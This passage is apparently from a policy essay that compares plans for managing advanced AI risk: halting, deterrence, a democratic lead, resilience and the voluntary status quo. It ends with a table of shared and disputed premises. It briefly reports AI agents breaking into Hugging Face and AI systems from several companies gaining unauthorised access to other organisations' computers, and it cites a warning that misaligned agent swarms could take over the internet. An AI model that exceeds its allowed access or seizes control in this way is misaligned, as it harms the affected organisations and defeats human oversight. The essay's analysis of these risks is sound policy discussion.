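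Those two aims limit each other. If China doesn't slow down, a country that leads by six months would lose its lead by delaying a year, while one that leads by 18 months would still be six months ahead. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei acknowledges that the size of the lead constrains how much democracies can slow down. Anthropic says the larger lead it describes might exist by 2028, but Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. If both are right, democracies will need the extra time before they have the lead that would make a delay possible.

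The strongest objection is that trying to widen the lead pushes the follower to race harder. The New Indian Express describes a KU Leuven and Future of Life Institute model of a two-country race. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. The model implies that the sprint ends when the follower becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. The article criticizes Amodei for devoting three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing.

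Anthropic replies that talks go best when the United States is well ahead, and that a close race would push both sides to cut corners. Later events give some support to each side. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. But later that month China agreed to the incident channel while American export controls were still in force. The controls evidently don't rule out talks, though an incident channel is a much smaller concession than a limit on AI development.

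A lead also helps little if careful work can't make the risk small. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build AI. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that bad choices can make things worse, but says Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that good choices can make the risk very small. The lead plan and the halt plan disagree mainly about whether good choices can do this. Scher and colleagues think nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, so a more careful company would still fail, only more slowly.

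Amodei takes the last premise seriously. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". For example, he would ban fully autonomous weapons at home. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that risks on this scale affect countries outside any coalition of democracies, and proposes that the United Nations help certify and restrict the most dangerous systems.

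### Building resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reject the threat premises behind the other three plans. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods around it. Likewise, once a capable model exists, people still have to turn it into products, and organisations have to learn to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to keep control of AI by fairly ordinary means, such as monitoring it and limiting its permissions.

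They recommend that governments concentrate on resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Many of the defences would be outside the AI model. For instance, a model asked to write a persuasive email can't easily distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email filter can check where the message came from.

The plan assumes that the threat will develop slowly enough for people to respond and that no single failure will be beyond recovery. For the plan to work, defenders must also be able to keep up with attackers, and somebody must pay for the defences before they are needed.

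Amodei expects much faster change, but he provides some support for the claim about slow adoption. He says a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through regulators, and that without reform AI will overload them. This is better evidence that AI's benefits will arrive slowly than that its dangers will, because a hospital has to reorganise itself to use AI well and an attacker may need only a computer. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, for example, didn't need any organisation to adopt them first.

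Anthropic reports that developers of the Firefox web browser fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025, with access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is good at finding software flaws. This is the best recent evidence for resilience, but it depended partly on Anthropic giving the model to selected partners first and withholding it from everyone else.

Defense may be harder in biology, where Amodei thinks attackers have a strong advantage and an attack could be far more severe. Scher and colleagues extend this concern into the main objection to resilience. They think it "overwhelmingly likely" that AI will lead to at least one catastrophic technology that is too difficult to defend against.

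A long list of possibilities can make a claim like this seem more likely than it is, as with the ways an engineered virus might be released. If ten technologies each have an independent 5% chance of being impossible to defend against, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will be. That rises to about 94% if each has a 25% chance. Scher and colleagues don't give figures that would justify "overwhelmingly likely". But a single such technology could defeat a plan that relies on resilience alone, so even a 40% chance would be a serious problem.

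Narayanan and Kapoor reply that restrictions can fail badly too, because restricting AI to a few companies makes everyone depend on them, and restrictions become harder to enforce as powerful models become cheaper to build. Scher and colleagues cite the same fall in cost as a reason to stop the research now. Who is right depends on whether governments could stop the research.

### Carrying on as now

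The current American approach relies mostly on voluntary action. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share their most advanced models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Kumari reports that Trump has since said "whoever wins AI wins" in opposing calls to slow down.

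Anyone defending this approach has to assume that the chance of catastrophe is small, or that warnings will come in time to act on them. They also have to assume that competing companies will respond to those warnings, and that the government could step in quickly if they didn't. The argument about winning also depends on the leader gaining a lasting advantage. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the idea that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins.

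The events of July are evidence about the first two assumptions. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) lists AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. Amodei says the OpenAI incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. So a warning came while the harm was small, and the companies tightened some of their controls in response. But the next incident may do more harm, and nobody knows how many warnings there will be.

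There is less reason to expect companies to hold back when it costs them a lot of money. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Many people died as a result. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls the current race for customers and investment "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes", and doesn't think the industry should police itself either. The premise that government will act quickly is also weak. Amodei points out that Congress can take several years to pass a law, and AI can change beyond recognition in that time.

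Defenders of carrying on reasonably reply that early rules may do more harm than good. Amodei himself thought so in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, and supported only laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that strict rules would protect large companies like Anthropic from new competitors. These are good reasons to choose rules carefully, but they aren't evidence that the danger is small or that the next warning will come in time.

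### What the plans share

The table compares the four plans and the current approach. Each row lists one premise that another plan also needs and one that another plan contradicts.

| Plan | Shared premise | Disputed premise | If the disputed premise is false | A step useful to other plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Advanced AI needs many chips, which governments can track (also lead) | Nobody can make superintelligence safe soon (lead disagrees) | The world gives up or delays large benefits for little extra safety | Keep a register of advanced chips |
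| Deterrence | A rival's superintelligence would be a grave threat (also lead) | Projects stay easy to sabotage (lead wants them secure) | Only missile strikes could stop a project | Set up a hotline for AI incidents |
| Lead | Powerful AI could arrive within a few years (also halt) | Careful developers can make it safe (halt disagrees) | The careful developer causes the catastrophe | Put independent evaluators inside companies |
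| Resilience | Dangers leave time to respond (also carrying on) | No failure is beyond recovery (halt disagrees) | One attack or loss of control is enough | Fix software flaws and prepare for pandemics |
| Carrying on | Warnings come in time (also resilience) | Companies will restrain themselves (halt disagrees) | Nobody stops a dangerous model | Test models before release |

Some steps would be worth taking under nearly any of these plans. A hotline costs little and could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. That matters most under deterrence, but it would be useful even if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Fixing software flaws protects people from ordinary criminals as well as from AI agents. Pandemic defences would also save lives in a natural outbreak.

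Independent evaluators could check whether companies keep voluntary promises, verify a slowdown, or give inspectors practice before a treaty. All three uses assume that the evaluators really are independent. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, which gives Accenture a reason not to upset its client.

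A register of advanced chips would make both export controls and a treaty work better, because governments would know where the chips were. But it would also show saboteurs where to strike, and China would be less likely to contribute to it if the United States were using it to cut off China's supply. Before setting one up, governments would have to agree on who could see it and what they could use it for.
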